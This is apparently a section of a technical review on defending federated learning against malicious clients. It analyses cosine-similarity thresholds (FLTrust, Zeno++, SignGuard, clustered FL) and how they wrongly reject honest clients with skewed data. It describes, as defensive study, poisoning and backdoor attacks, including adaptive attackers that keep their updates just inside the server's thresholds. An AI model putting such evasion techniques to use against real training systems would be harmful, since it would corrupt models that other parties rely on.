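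FLTrust has held up against some newer attacks. *XFED* (2026) introduced an attack in which malicious clients do not coordinate. On a dataset of shopping records, this attack did more damage than earlier ones in almost every test, except when the server used FLTrust.

Other defences have adopted the cut at zero. In *GuardFed* (2025), the server trains its reference model on synthetic data, computes the same trust score as FLTrust, and combines it with a measure of how fairly the client's model treats different groups.

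The cut at zero does not always affect the result. Perifanis and Pavlidis repeated their sketch-recognition experiments with FLTrust. All ten clients, honest or malicious, had a positive trust score in every round of every run, so the server never excluded anyone. With five malicious clients, FLTrust still reduced the backdoor's success rate from 31% to about 4% by limiting the length of the malicious updates and giving them less weight.

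### What happens without the cut at zero

Cao and colleagues also tested FLTrust without the cut, using the raw cosines as weights. On MNIST with *q* = 0.5, the error was 28% without an attack and between 90% and 94% under all five attacks, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. With the cut, the error was 5% or 6% throughout.

The three-client example helps explain why. With the raw cosines as weights, B's weight is −0.6, so its rescaled update (−1.2, 1.6) contributes (0.72, −0.96) to the sum. The negative weight reverses B's honest update and makes its contribution identical to the malicious client's.

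The negative weight also reduces the sum that the server divides by, from 1.4 to 0.8. The combined update becomes (3.4, −1.2), which is 1.8 times as long as the reference. If the cosines nearly cancel, dividing by their sum can make the update very large, and if the sum is negative, the division reverses the update's direction. Non-IID data make negative cosines more common among honest clients, so either problem can occur without an attacker.

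The experiment therefore shows that negative weights are harmful. Cao and colleagues did not test giving updates with negative cosines a small positive weight, so the experiment does not show that these updates should have zero weight.

In tests, removing the rescaling entirely did serious harm only under the scaling attack, and otherwise the error stayed between 5% and 8%. When the server shortened long updates but didn't lengthen short ones, the error was 6% in every test. Most of the benefit therefore comes from shortening long updates, since lengthening short ones reduced the error by at most one percentage point.

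### Hard thresholds at zero and below

A hard threshold gives every accepted update the same weight. In the three-client example, a threshold of zero accepts A and the attacker and rejects B, as FLTrust does. With equal weights and the same rescaling, the combined update is (1.4, −0.2), so the attacker moves the second parameter slightly in its own direction.

Hard thresholds and FLTrust differ most for cosines close to zero. In a model with *d* parameters, the cosine between the reference and a vector of random noise is typically about 1/√*d* in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. For a million parameters this is 0.001. A hard threshold of zero accepts half of these noise vectors at full weight, whereas FLTrust gives that half weights of about 0.001.

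A server that expects unusual honest clients can set the threshold below zero. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, did this in a system that detects attacks on the computer networks of oilfields. Each site trains on its own traffic, and some sites see kinds of attack that others rarely encounter. The server accepts an update *uᵢ* only if it satisfies both

‖*uᵢ*‖ ≤ κ‖*r*‖ and cos(*uᵢ*, *r*) ≥ τ,

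where *r* is an update trained on a root dataset. Aljumaily and colleagues compared τ = 0 with a "tolerant" threshold of τ = −0.3, which accepts angles of up to about 107 degrees. The lower threshold is meant to admit honest updates from sites with a skewed mix of classes. In their tests it did reject fewer honest updates, but it also gave attackers more room.

They chose the length limit from six early rounds of training without attackers. A typical honest update was 1.22 times as long as the reference and the longest was 2.07 times as long, so they set κ to 3.5. In the three-client example, this limit would be 7. It would stop the malicious update, whose length is 10, but the attacker could halve the update to (3, −4) and pass. Client B's update is within the limit at length 5, but its cosine of −0.6 is too low even for the tolerant threshold.

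The sites split each update into two random-looking parts and send one to each of two servers, so that neither server sees the update itself. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore rewrote the test to avoid division and square roots, which are expensive to compute on hidden numbers. If δ is the inner product of the update with a vector of length 1 in the reference direction, the tolerant test accepts the update when

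δ ≥ 0 or δ² ≤ τ²‖*uᵢ*‖².

The test rejects B because δ is −3, so δ² is 9, which exceeds the limit τ²‖*uᵢ*‖² = 0.09 × 25 = 2.25. An update of (−1, 4) would pass, because δ² would be 1, which is below its limit of 0.09 × 17 = 1.53.

An update with a cosine of exactly −0.3 moves the model backwards along the reference by 30% of the update's length, and sideways by 95% of it. To first order, this makes the model slightly worse on the root dataset. The server accepts the update anyway because the sideways movement may contain something useful that the root dataset does not cover, though it may also be worthless. The detector had 2,319 parameters, so random noise would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A threshold of −0.3 would accept almost all of this noise, and the length limit would then have to contain the damage.

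Zeno++ can also have a negative threshold, and its threshold changes during training. The server rescales each proposed gradient *g* to the length of its own gradient *v*, then accepts it if

γ(*v* · *g*) − ρ‖*g*‖² ≥ −γε.

Here γ is the learning rate, ρ sets the penalty for length, and ε is a tolerance. Since the two vectors have the same length, dividing by γ‖*v*‖² turns the rule into a cosine threshold:

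cos(*v*, *g*) ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖*v*‖².

When ε is zero, the threshold is the positive number ρ/γ. Otherwise it falls as the server's gradient *v* shrinks, which usually happens as training converges. If ρ/γ and ε are both 0.1, for example, the threshold is 0 when *v* has length 1 and −0.3 when it has length 0.5. Xie and colleagues note that a non-zero ε can make the threshold negative, so the test accepts more updates but also misses more malicious ones.

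### Cut-offs that depend on the round's scores

The typical cosine varies with the model, the data and the stage of training, so some servers calculate a new cut-off from each round's scores. Muñoz-González and colleagues set it a certain number of standard deviations from the median. *USPLIT-VQA* (2026) uses the mean instead. It trains a model that answers questions about images, with parts of the network on the clients and part on the server. A client's score is its average cosine with the other clients, with more weight on those that have a good reputation. The server sets bounds λ standard deviations above and below the mean score.

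The choice between mean and median matters when there are many attackers. Suppose seven honest clients score 0.5 and three attackers score −0.5. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so a cut-off two standard deviations below the mean is at −0.72. All three attackers pass because their own scores have lowered the mean and widened the spread. The median is 0.5, so a cut-off two standard deviations below it is at −0.42, and all three fail. A fixed threshold of zero would also have rejected them.

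In any set of scores, at most 1/(1 + λ²) can lie λ or more standard deviations below the mean. With λ = 2, the lower bound can therefore exclude at most a fifth of the clients in one pass, even if more of them are malicious. This limit also prevents mass rejection of honest clients.

A relative cut-off also does not show whether an update would reduce the loss. If nine clients have cosines of about 0.50 with a root-dataset reference and a tenth has 0.45, the tenth may be rejected for being far outside that round's usual range, even though its update would still improve the model on the root dataset. In another round, a client with a negative cosine may pass because many others have negative cosines too.

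### Soft weights

The server can give every update some weight instead of applying a cut-off. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (2026) takes the cosine between each update and the parameter-by-parameter median of the submitted updates. It converts this cosine into a score between 0 and 1 and lowers the score of unusually long updates. The result is one component of a trust score that also depends on the client's record.

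A simple rule of this kind gives each update a weight of (1 + *c*)/2, where *c* is its cosine. The table compares these weights with those from the other rules, all before the server divides by the total weight.

| Cosine | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at −0.3 | FLTrust | Soft weight (1 + *c*)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
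| −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Soft weights give honest clients with negative cosines some influence, but they do the same for attackers. Suppose seven honest clients each have a cosine of 0.4, and three attackers reverse their updates, so each has a cosine of −0.4. A cosine of 0.4 is realistic, since the average trust score was 0.384 when Perifanis and Pavlidis ran FLTrust without attackers. FLTrust ignores the three attackers. Soft weights give each honest client 0.7 and each attacker 0.3. If all the updates have the same length, the model then moves only 69% as far along the reference as it would without the attack.

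Soft weights don't necessarily preserve the honest client's contribution either. In the three-client example, B gets a weight of 0.2 and the attacker gets 0.8. With rescaling, the combined update is about (1.14, 0.06), so the second parameter still barely moves.

### Comparing the signs of single parameters

Two different kinds of test may be called sign-based. One checks the sign of the cosine, which is a single number for the whole update. The other, used by some defences, checks the sign of each coordinate of the update.

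Suppose the server replaces every positive number in an update with 1 and every negative number with −1, and does the same to the reference. If the two resulting vectors have *d* entries and differ in *h* of them, the matching entries add *d* − *h* to the inner product and the others subtract *h*. Both vectors have length √*d*, so the cosine is

(*d* − 2*h*)/*d* = 1 − 2*h*/*d*.

A cosine threshold of zero then corresponds to *h* = *d*/2, so the server rejects any update that differs from the reference in more than half of the signs.

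FLOD, which Aljumaily and colleagues discuss as a forerunner of their own defence, compares updates in this binary form. Two servers jointly compare the signs in each client's update with those in an update from a small root dataset, without seeing the client's update. Counting disagreements between signs is simpler than multiplying hidden decimal numbers. Aljumaily and colleagues note that FLOD's developers tested it against random noise and label flipping, but not against an attacker who adapts to the test.

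Keeping only the signs can reverse the decision, because every parameter then counts equally. For example, a reference of (4, 1, 1) and an update of (3, −1, −1) have an inner product of 10 and a cosine of 0.71, but they disagree on two signs out of three, so the cosine of their sign vectors is −1/3 and the update fails the binary test. With the same reference, an update of (−3, 1, 1) fails the ordinary test but passes the binary one, although to first order it would make the model worse on the root dataset.

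Such reversals are less likely when no small group of parameters dominates. If each pair of corresponding numbers behaves like a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero, a cosine of 0.6 becomes about 0.41 in a large model, and its sign stays the same.

### SignGuard

*Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents SignGuard, a defence that counts how many numbers in each client's gradient are positive, negative or zero, and looks for clients whose proportions are unusual. It does not compare the signs with a reference.

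This defense is meant partly to stop an attack called Little is Enough. The attackers estimate the average μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter, then send μ − *z*σ, where *z* is a small number such as 0.3. Because σ is often larger than the magnitude of μ, even a small *z* can change the sign of many values in the update.

Xu and colleagues proved that such a gradient can have a higher cosine with the true average than some honest gradients have, even with IID data. For example, suppose μ is 0.1 for half the parameters and −0.1 for the other half, and σ is 1 for all of them. With *z* = 0.3, the attackers send −0.2 for the first half and −0.4 for the second. Their cosine with the true average is 0.32, whereas an honest client's in a large model is only about 0.10, because random variation dominates its gradient. A cosine test would therefore rank the attackers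 above the honest clients. However, the attackers' values are all negative, while about half of an honest client's are positive.

SignGuard works as follows:

1. The server finds the median length of the gradients and keeps those between 0.1 and 3 times that length.
2. It picks 10% of the parameters at random and calculates each client's proportions of positive, negative and zero values.
3. It clusters the clients by these proportions and keeps the largest cluster.
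4. It averages the gradients that pass both tests, after shortening any that are longer than the median.

Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard on CIFAR-10 with IID data and 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. Under the Little is Enough attack, SignGuard kept 95% of honest gradients and no malicious ones. It did much worse against sign-flip attacks, keeping only 69% of honest gradients and letting through 39% of malicious ones. If about half of a gradient's values are positive and half negative, flipping every sign leaves the proportions almost unchanged.

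A second version, SignGuard-Sim, therefore adds cosine similarity to the features it clusters. It has no root dataset to provide a reference, so it can either compare each client's gradient with the previous round's combined gradient or use the median of that client's cosines with the others. Under the sign-flip attack, adding cosine similarity reduced the share of malicious gradients kept to 10% and raised the share of honest gradients kept to 76%. But under the Little is Enough attack, SignGuard-Sim kept only 77% of honest gradients, compared with 95% for the version without cosines. Accuracy was still 92.6%, compared with 93.2% for plain averaging without an attack, because the clients had IID data and the honest gradients that were kept could easily replace those rejected.

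Xu and colleagues warn that SignGuard may also filter out honest gradients, especially when data are non-IID. Label skew can change the proportions of signs. In a common type of digit classifier, the last layer's inputs are never negative, so a client with only images of the digit 3 increases the last-layer weights for 3 and decreases those for the other nine digits. About 90% of its non-zero changes in that layer are negative, while a client with all ten digits has a more even mix. If most clients have mixed data, the client with only 3s may fall outside the largest cluster, as an attacker would.

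## Why honest updates can point away from the reference

A client that holds only 3s is a problem for a cosine test, as it is for SignGuard. Its data push the model to predict 3 more often, but a reference computed from mixed data contains little or no such push. The angle between the two updates depends on the client's mix of classes and is easy to calculate in simple cases.

### Updates as mixtures of class directions

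Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, analysed honest updates under pure label skew, where clients differ only in their class proportions. Suppose each client takes one training step from the same global model. Let the class direction *d*(*z*) be the average update that this step would produce from examples of class *z* alone. If a share *pᵢ*(*z*) of client *i*'s examples belongs to class *z*, the client's expected update is

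*gᵢ* = Σ *pᵢ*(*z*) *d*(*z*),

where the sum runs over all classes. The formula holds because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. For a client with 80% cats and 20% dogs, the expected update is 0.8 times the cat direction plus 0.2 times the dog direction.

With two classes, the expected updates of all honest clients lie on the line segment between the two class directions, and with three classes they lie in a triangle. With ten classes they vary in only nine dimensions, however many parameters the model has. Bao and He checked this on handwritten digits with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The variation among honest gradients was concentrated in the first nine directions.

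A client's actual update differs from its expected update by chance, because the client trains on a limited number of examples. Bao and He call this difference the inner deviation. The outer deviation is the difference between the client's expected update and the average over all honest clients. Larger batches reduce the inner deviation, but the outer deviation remains because it comes from the class proportions.

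The mixture formula fails when clients have different inputs for the same class, as when two hospitals use different scanners, or when they give the same input different labels, because each client then has its own class directions. The formula also becomes less accurate when clients take several local steps. After the first step, the clients' models differ, and the class directions depend on the model. A client with only 3s soon classifies them correctly, so its later steps add little in the original direction.

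In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated class directions from a small trusted dataset and computed the share of each honest update's squared length that no mixture of these directions could explain. In the last layer of a digit classifier, the median share was 0.14 with one local step, 0.25 with two and 0.36 with five.

Differences in the inputs mattered less in Sun and colleagues' tests. When the clients' CIFAR-10 photos had altered colours, rotations or other distortions and the trusted photos did not, the median share in the last layer was 0.06 to 0.07. They warn that other kinds of difference between clients could give a different result.

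### The output biases of a classifier

A classifier converts its class scores into probabilities. Its last layer usually has one parameter per class, the output bias, that raises or lowers the score of that class for every input. With the standard loss for classification, one training step at learning rate β changes the bias of class *z* by

β(*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)),

where *p*(*z*) is the share of the client's examples in class *z* and *q*(*z*) is the average probability that the model gives to class *z* on those examples. The step therefore raises the biases of classes that the model predicts too rarely on the client's data. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) derives the expected change over a whole pass through the data from the same label proportions. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses the relation in reverse, to estimate from a client's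 update how mixed its labels are.

Suppose there are ten classes and the untrained model gives each a probability of 0.1. With β = 1, a client with only 3s raises the bias for 3 by 0.9 and lowers each of the other nine by 0.1. A client with only 7s does the same for 7. The inner product of the two updates is

2 × 0.9 × (−0.1) + 8 × (−0.1)² = −0.10,

and each has a squared length of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90. Their cosine is −0.10/0.90 = −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. Both clients are honest, but each would fail a sign test that used the other's biases as the reference.

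A root dataset with a slight imbalance gives the same result. Suppose it has 109 images of 3 and 99 of every other digit. Its update raises the bias for 3 by 0.009 and lowers each of the others by 0.001, which is a hundredth of the update from the client with only 3s. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the client with only 7s again has a cosine of −1/9, as does every client whose data lean even slightly towards one digit other than 3.

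For other mixes, if the model's predictions are uniform, the cosine of the bias updates is negative when a random example from the client and a random example from the root dataset have less than a one-in-ten chance of sharing a class. For a client with a single class, this chance is the root dataset's share of that class. If the server draws 100 examples at random from ten balanced classes, a given class has about a 45% chance of getting fewer than ten examples, and so a share below one tenth.

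A root dataset with exactly ten examples of each class would leave the biases unchanged, so the biases would have no reference direction. The chance of drawing such a dataset at random is about 1 in 42 million.

The value of −1/9 depends on uniform predictions, and cosines can become more negative as the model learns. Suppose a partly trained model's only error is to give 10% probability to 8 for images of 3s and 10% to 3 for images of 8s. The client with only 3s then raises the bias for 3 by 0.1 and lowers the bias for 8 by 0.1. A client with only 8s does the reverse, so the cosine of their bias updates is −1.

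This calculation covers only the ten output biases, in a network that may have more than a million parameters. If predictions are uniform, the cosine between two one-class clients' updates to the last layer's weights is −1/9 times the cosine between their average inputs to that layer. In networks where these inputs are never negative, the cosine between the updates lies between −1/9 and 0. No such rule holds for the earlier layers, where updates from clients with different digits may agree because recognising any of the digits involves detecting strokes and curves.

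### Adding a shared part

A simple model of the whole update combines this agreement with the conflict over classes. Suppose each of ten class directions is the sum of a shared part of length *m* and a class-specific part of length *s*. The class-specific parts are at right angles to the shared part and, as with the output biases, have a cosine of −1/9 with one another. The cosine between two clients that each hold one class, and not the same one, is then

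(*m*² − *s*²/9) / (*m*² + *s*²).

The cosine is negative when *s* is more than three times *m*. With *m* = 1 and *s* = 2 it is 0.11, and with *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 2 it is −0.05. In the earlier calculation for collusion tests, the individual parts were at right angles to one another, so the cosines could not be negative.

If the root dataset has equal numbers of every class, the class-specific parts cancel, leaving only the shared part, and every honest client has a positive cosine with the reference. But a random sample of 100 examples typically has about three too many or too few in each class, for example 13 of each of five digits and seven of each of the other five. For a client whose examples are all of one of the less common digits, the cosine then becomes negative once *s* exceeds about 5.5 times *m*. If the root dataset has no examples of the client's digit, the limit is again 3 times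 *m*.

The table gives the cosine between this client's update and three possible references, with *s* = 2 throughout.

| Shared part *m* | Another one-class client | Exactly balanced root dataset | Root dataset with 13 of five digits and seven of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.11 |

A small, nearly balanced root dataset is therefore a much better reference than another client, as long as the shared part is large. These figures leave out the inner deviation. A sample of 100 images differs from the clients' data in more than its class counts, and that difference brings the cosines closer to zero.

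### Why the test weakens as training converges

If all ten classes are equally common across the federation, the class-specific parts also cancel in the average of all honest updates, leaving only the shared part. Training moves the model along this average, which approaches zero as training converges, so *m* shrinks. The class-specific parts need not shrink as fast, because different clients' data can still favor opposing changes to the model. Reading down a column of the table shows the effect.

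Only the ratio of *s* to *m* matters. For example, a lower learning rate in later rounds shortens both parts of a one-step update by the same factor, so its cosines don't change.

A small trusted dataset may capture little of an honest update late in training. Sun and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and calculated class directions from 20 trusted images per class. Together, these directions accounted for 25% of the squared length of honest updates at round 299, 16% at round 599, 12% at round 899 and 5% at round 1,499.

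These shares limit the cosine a server could obtain. A one-step reference trained on the same images is a mixture of the images' class directions, so its squared cosine with an honest update cannot exceed the share those directions account for. The cosine would typically be at most about 0.50 at round 299 and 0.23 at round 1,499.

Much of the decline probably comes from the small sample. Sun and colleagues measured the overlap between the space spanned by the trusted class directions and the space spanned by directions calculated from all the clients' data. It fell from 0.70 to 0.34 between the same two rounds. In the last layer, the overlap stayed near 0.97, and the trusted directions accounted for 85% to 92% of the squared length. A server that compares only the last layer would therefore keep more of the signal, but label proportions also affect that layer most directly.

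### Secure-CHG and the claim of a coin toss

Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, call this problem "Late-stage Failure" and go further, arguing that near convergence the probability of a negative cosine approaches one half for honest and malicious clients alike. They assume that every client's update shrinks to zero length, that honest updates become zero-mean random noise, and that attackers send updates of similar size that imitate this noise.

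Shrinking the updates would not by itself change any cosine, and honest updates do not always shrink to zero. *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) studies clients from two groups with different data. At convergence, the weighted average of the two groups' gradients is zero. If both gradients are zero, one model fits everyone. Otherwise the gradients cancel, so both groups still send updates of substantial length and the cosine between the groups is −1.

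The assumption of zero-mean noise suits honest clients with IID data. With label skew, the average over all honest clients can be zero even though each client's own expected update is not. If the root dataset has too few examples of a client's main class, that client tends to fail the test round after round rather than at random, because neither its data nor the root dataset changes.

Even if honest updates were pure noise, the figure of one half would not apply to the cosine test in Secure-CHG. That test's reference is the mean of all updates, including the client's own. With 20 clients, one twentieth of the reference is the client's own update, which always has a positive inner product with itself. If the updates are independent noise of equal length in a model with a million parameters, the other 19 are almost at right angles to it. Each client's cosine with the mean is then about 1/√20,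 or 0.22, with random variation of about 0.001, so practically none are negative.

Negative cosines become more common if the noise lies in fewer dimensions. If the noise lay only in the nine dimensions in which ten-class mixtures vary, about a quarter of the 20 clients, still well below half, would have a negative cosine with the mean.

The claim is more accurate when the reference comes from a root dataset. The server computes that reference without using the client's update, so if both were independent noise, their cosine would be equally likely to be positive or negative. If the reference is instead the mean of all updates, the test would fail late in training mainly by accepting nearly everyone, including attackers who imitate honest noise. With a root dataset, the server would also reject about half of the honest clients.

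The assumption about attackers is plausible for a single round, but over many rounds, random updates with a mean of zero would not move the model steadily towards a backdoor. An effective attack needs some consistent component, although that component may be too small to notice in any one update.

Che and colleagues tested Multi-Krum against an attack in which 20% of clients tried to make the model classify cats as dogs. The defence worked for about 20 rounds, but the attack success rate averaged 42% over the next 30. Multi-Krum selects updates by distance, so this experiment does not show how often cosines become negative.

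Secure-CHG uses its cosine test mainly in early training. Once the global loss stops falling quickly, it relies on a score that includes each client's training loss. Che and colleagues treat a negative cosine in the early stage as a reliable sign of malice, but in the same paper they criticise methods that reward clients for similar updates, because clients with rare features naturally send different ones.

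### Cosines measured among honest clients

Single training steps can produce negative cosines even when clients have the same kind of data. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) compared the updates of honest clients in pairs, with no attack. They divided handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 among 20 clients, either at random or with strong label skew (α = 0.1). Each client sent either the gradient from a single batch of 64 or 128 images or the update from 50 local steps.

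With single batches, the cosines varied widely and many were negative, whether the data were IID or not. After 50 local steps on IID data, the updates pointed in almost the same direction. The cosines were lower after 50 steps on skewed data.

Chance differences between batches probably explain the negative cosines with IID data. A batch of 64 images from ten balanced classes contains 6.4 of each class on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. A single step therefore has some label skew even when the client's whole dataset has none. Purely random noise spread over all the parameters would instead give cosines close to zero.

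Over several steps, these chance differences partly cancel while the shared part adds up. Suppose the cosine between two clients' updates is 0.1 after one step, the shared part is the same in every step, and the noise is independent. After 50 steps, the shared part is 50 times as long and the noise only about seven times as long, which raises the cosine to 0.85. The effect of label skew in a client's dataset does not cancel, because it pulls in a similar direction at every step.

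Longer local training can make honest clients' updates more or less similar, depending on their data. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) reports the opposite pattern to Li, Ngai and Voigt's results on IID data. With 50 clients per round, the average cosine between their updates fell close to zero after a few rounds of FedAvg on every task. It was noticeably higher when clients sent single gradients, especially in the middle of training. The tasks included text from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where people write about different subjects. Local training may therefore have increased the effect of differences between clients' data.

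Client updates can disagree strongly even when their average pairwise cosine is close to zero. The average cosine over all pairs of *N* vectors cannot be below −1/(*N* − 1), which is about −0.02 for 50 clients. If the updates from 25 clients pointed one way and those from the other 25 pointed exactly the opposite way, the average would be about −0.02, although more than half of the pairs would have a cosine of −1.

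Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning*, measured the highest cosine between any two honest updates. Although the clients had IID datasets of equal size, this maximum fell sharply to about zero after several rounds. All the updates were then nearly at right angles to one another, as they would be if independent noise dominated them.

Wan and colleagues attribute the fall in cosine similarity to honest gradients approaching zero as the model converges. Shrinking lengths cannot be the cause, because cosine similarity does not depend on length. More likely, the part of the gradients that honest clients share shrinks faster than the noise. Their defence looks for groups of suspiciously similar clients, and it allows for the fall by lowering its cosine threshold for suspicion from round to round until it reaches a fixed minimum.

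### When a low cosine means different data

Sattler and colleagues use low cosines to find honest clients that need different models. One of their examples is a classifier trained to predict which faces people find attractive, when some clients like glasses and others do not. No single model can fit both groups. In clustered federated learning, the server handles such cases as follows:

1. It trains one model in the usual way until the average update is close to zero.
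2. It checks whether any client's own update is still long. If none is, one model fits everyone and the server stops.
3. Otherwise, it splits the clients into two clusters so that the highest cosine between clients in different clusters is as low as possible.
4. Each cluster continues training its own model, and the server repeats the procedure within it.

The second step matters because clients can have different data and still benefit from the same model. Splitting such clients would reduce accuracy because each cluster would learn from fewer examples.

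Attackers can produce the same pattern as an honest minority. Suppose 80 clients like glasses, 20 do not, and all have datasets of equal size. When training converges, the updates of the two groups cancel, so each minority update is four times as long as a majority update and points in exactly the opposite direction. Twenty attackers who reversed a majority client's update and multiplied it by four would send the same vectors as the honest minority. Sattler and colleagues list attackers as a special case of clients whose data do not fit a common model.

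Even with a root dataset, the server would reject honest clients, and the labelers' taste would determine which ones. If the labelers like glasses, the reference points in the same direction as the 80 clients' updates, and the other 20 clients' updates have a cosine of −1 with it. The server rejects the 80 instead if the labelers dislike glasses.

Li and colleagues chose cosine similarity for their running-average defence because earlier work had shown that it can distinguish clients with different data, yet their defence discards the smaller of two dissimilar clusters as malicious. To support this, they plotted the updates of 50 clients, 34% of them faulty or malicious, and the bad updates were separated from the rest. Sattler and colleagues' analysis implies that the updates of honest groups with conflicting data would be separated too.

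In *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the servers group clients by a version of cosine similarity, average the updates within each cluster separately, and return each average only to the clients in that cluster. The servers therefore don't have to decide which cluster is malicious, and attackers in a cluster of their own affect only their own model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an honest client may still be grouped with attackers if its update is more like theirs than like those of other honest clients.

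## How many honest clients are rejected, and what it costs

Few papers report how many honest clients were rejected. Cao and colleagues, for example, reported FLTrust's error rates but not how many honest clients received a trust score of zero. Aljumaily and colleagues gave the most detailed counts, from tests of their oilfield intrusion detector with cosine thresholds of 0 and −0.3.

### Ten oilfield sites at two thresholds

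The experiment used simulated sites and data from Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of industrial network traffic. The detector classifies each flow, a record of traffic between machines, as normal or as one of 14 types of attack. Aljumaily and colleagues sampled 222,947 flows, 45% of them normal. Most attack types had about 10,000 flows, but the two rarest had 1,214 and 1,001.

The root dataset was a stratified sample of 1,500 flows. If it kept the class proportions of the full dataset, it contained about 670 normal flows and only seven or eight of each of the two rarest attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues held out a fifth of the full dataset for testing and divided the rest among ten sites, using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5. Each site held between 6,572 and 38,532 flows, and attacks made up between 14% and 95% of its traffic. Every site took 30 local training steps in each of 30 rounds.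 They ran the experiment with ten random seeds.

The main measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 score for each class combines the share of that class's flows that the detector finds with the share of its detections of that class that are correct. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the 15 class scores, so a rare attack counts as much as normal traffic.

| | τ = 0 | τ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
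| Honest updates rejected, no attack | 16.5% | 0.9% |
| Honest updates rejected, rounds 20 to 30 | 32–33% | 2–5% |
| Macro-F1, no attack | 0.701 | 0.708 |
| Macro-F1, 20% sign-flip attackers | 0.684 | 0.696 |
| Macro-F1, 20% adaptive attackers | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Macro-F1, 30% adaptive attackers | 0.640 | 0.571 |

A run without attackers has 300 honest updates. The stricter threshold rejected about 50 of them, and the tolerant one rejected about three. The length limit was the same for both, so nearly all the extra rejected updates had cosines between −0.3 and 0.

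The rejections hardly lowered the detector's score. FedAvg, which rejects nobody, scored 0.706, and the difference between the scores at the two thresholds is smaller than their uncertainty. With ten sites and this degree of skew, most classes probably occur at several sites, so the accepted updates can make up for a rejected one. A site that fails the test in one round may also pass it in the next.

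### Why rejections rose late in training

In rounds 20 to 30, the server rejected about a third of honest updates at τ = 0 and 5% at τ = −0.3. Aljumaily and colleagues do not state whether these rates come from runs with attackers. The rate at τ = 0 could come from runs without attackers, since their average of 16.5% over all rounds would then mean about 7% in the first 19. The rate at τ = −0.3 may come from runs with attackers, since the average of 0.9% without them allows at most about 2.5% in rounds 20 to 30.

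The late rejections probably occurred because the cosines of honest updates fell, as the part of the updates that clients share shrank faster than the parts that differ. Aljumaily and colleagues write that the rejections occurred as honest updates "gradually aligned with the root reference", but this cannot be the explanation, because closer alignment would raise the cosines and the test would reject fewer updates. A rejection rate of about a third is still below the one half expected if honest updates were pure noise, as Che and colleagues assume.

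In other experiments, cosines fell during training. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* reports that by round 1,500 of training on handwritten characters, the average cosine between clients' single gradients had fallen close to the near-zero average for FedAvg updates.

Late in training, a client's update can point well away from the direction that would reduce that client's own loss fastest. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) measures the cosine between the two on CIFAR-10. With a Dirichlet split, the median cosine fell from 0.85 in round 1 to 0.28 in round 60. When no two clients shared a class, it fell from 0.66 to 0.38. At a cosine of 0.28, only 8% of the update's squared length lies along the direction that most reduces the client's loss. A low cosine with the server's reference late in training is therefore weak evidence about which direction would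 suit the client's data, and even weaker evidence about whether the client is honest.

### What the stricter threshold buys

The adaptive attackers know the threshold, the reference and the length limit. They send updates designed to increase the loss, with 95% of the permitted length and a cosine 0.02 above the threshold, so the server never rejects them.

The length limit is 3.5 times the length of the reference, so each malicious update is about 3.3 times as long as the reference. With τ = −0.3, a malicious update can have a cosine similarity of −0.28 to the reference, which pushes the model backwards by 0.93 reference lengths before averaging. With τ = 0, the cosine similarity has to be slightly positive, so the attacker can do harm only by moving the model sideways.

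The advantage of the stricter threshold, τ = 0, depends on attackers using the extra tolerance that τ = −0.3 allows. Aljumaily and colleagues first kept the attackers' cosine at 0.02 under both thresholds. Macro-F1 at τ = −0.3 was then about 0.68 with 20% attackers and 0.65 with 30%, practically the same as at τ = 0. When they later let the attackers use the full tolerance, macro-F1 at τ = −0.3 fell by 0.034 with 20% attackers and by 0.075 with 30%.

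A tighter limit on the length of updates can replace the stricter threshold. When the server kept τ = −0.3 but shortened accepted updates to at most the length of the reference, macro-F1 with 30% attackers rose from 0.571 to 0.641, about the same as the 0.640 at τ = 0. With no attack, the shortening lowered macro-F1 by only 0.011. Aljumaily and colleagues did not combine the tighter limit with τ = 0.

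Both thresholds were far better than no cosine test. With 30% adaptive attackers, FedAvg scored 0.046 and the length limit alone scored 0.039. Multi-Krum did best, at 0.693, but the attack was not designed against it. Simpler attacks did less damage, so the test had less to prevent. The server rejected 90% of label-flipping updates and 87% of updates from sites that relabelled all attacks as normal, but these two kinds of poisoning lowered FedAvg's score by only 0.033 and 0.017, respectively.

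Rejecting honest sites also gives the remaining attackers more influence. Suppose the server accepts three attackers and seven honest sites. If each attacker sends an update of the maximum permitted length, 3.5 reference lengths, together they can move the average by 3 × 3.5/10 = 1.05 reference lengths. If the server rejects two of the honest sites, they can move it by 10.5/8 = 1.31.

This effect was extreme when Aljumaily and colleagues replaced the root-dataset reference with the previous round's average. Even without an attack, the server rejected 21% of honest updates, and macro-F1 was 0.670. With 20% adaptive attackers, the attackers captured the reference. The server then rejected 85% of honest updates, accepting on average about one of the eight honest sites per round alongside two attackers. Macro-F1 fell to 0.012, lower than the score of about 0.04 that a detector would get by labelling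 all traffic normal. With 30% attackers, the server rejected 97% of honest updates, and macro-F1 was 0.017.

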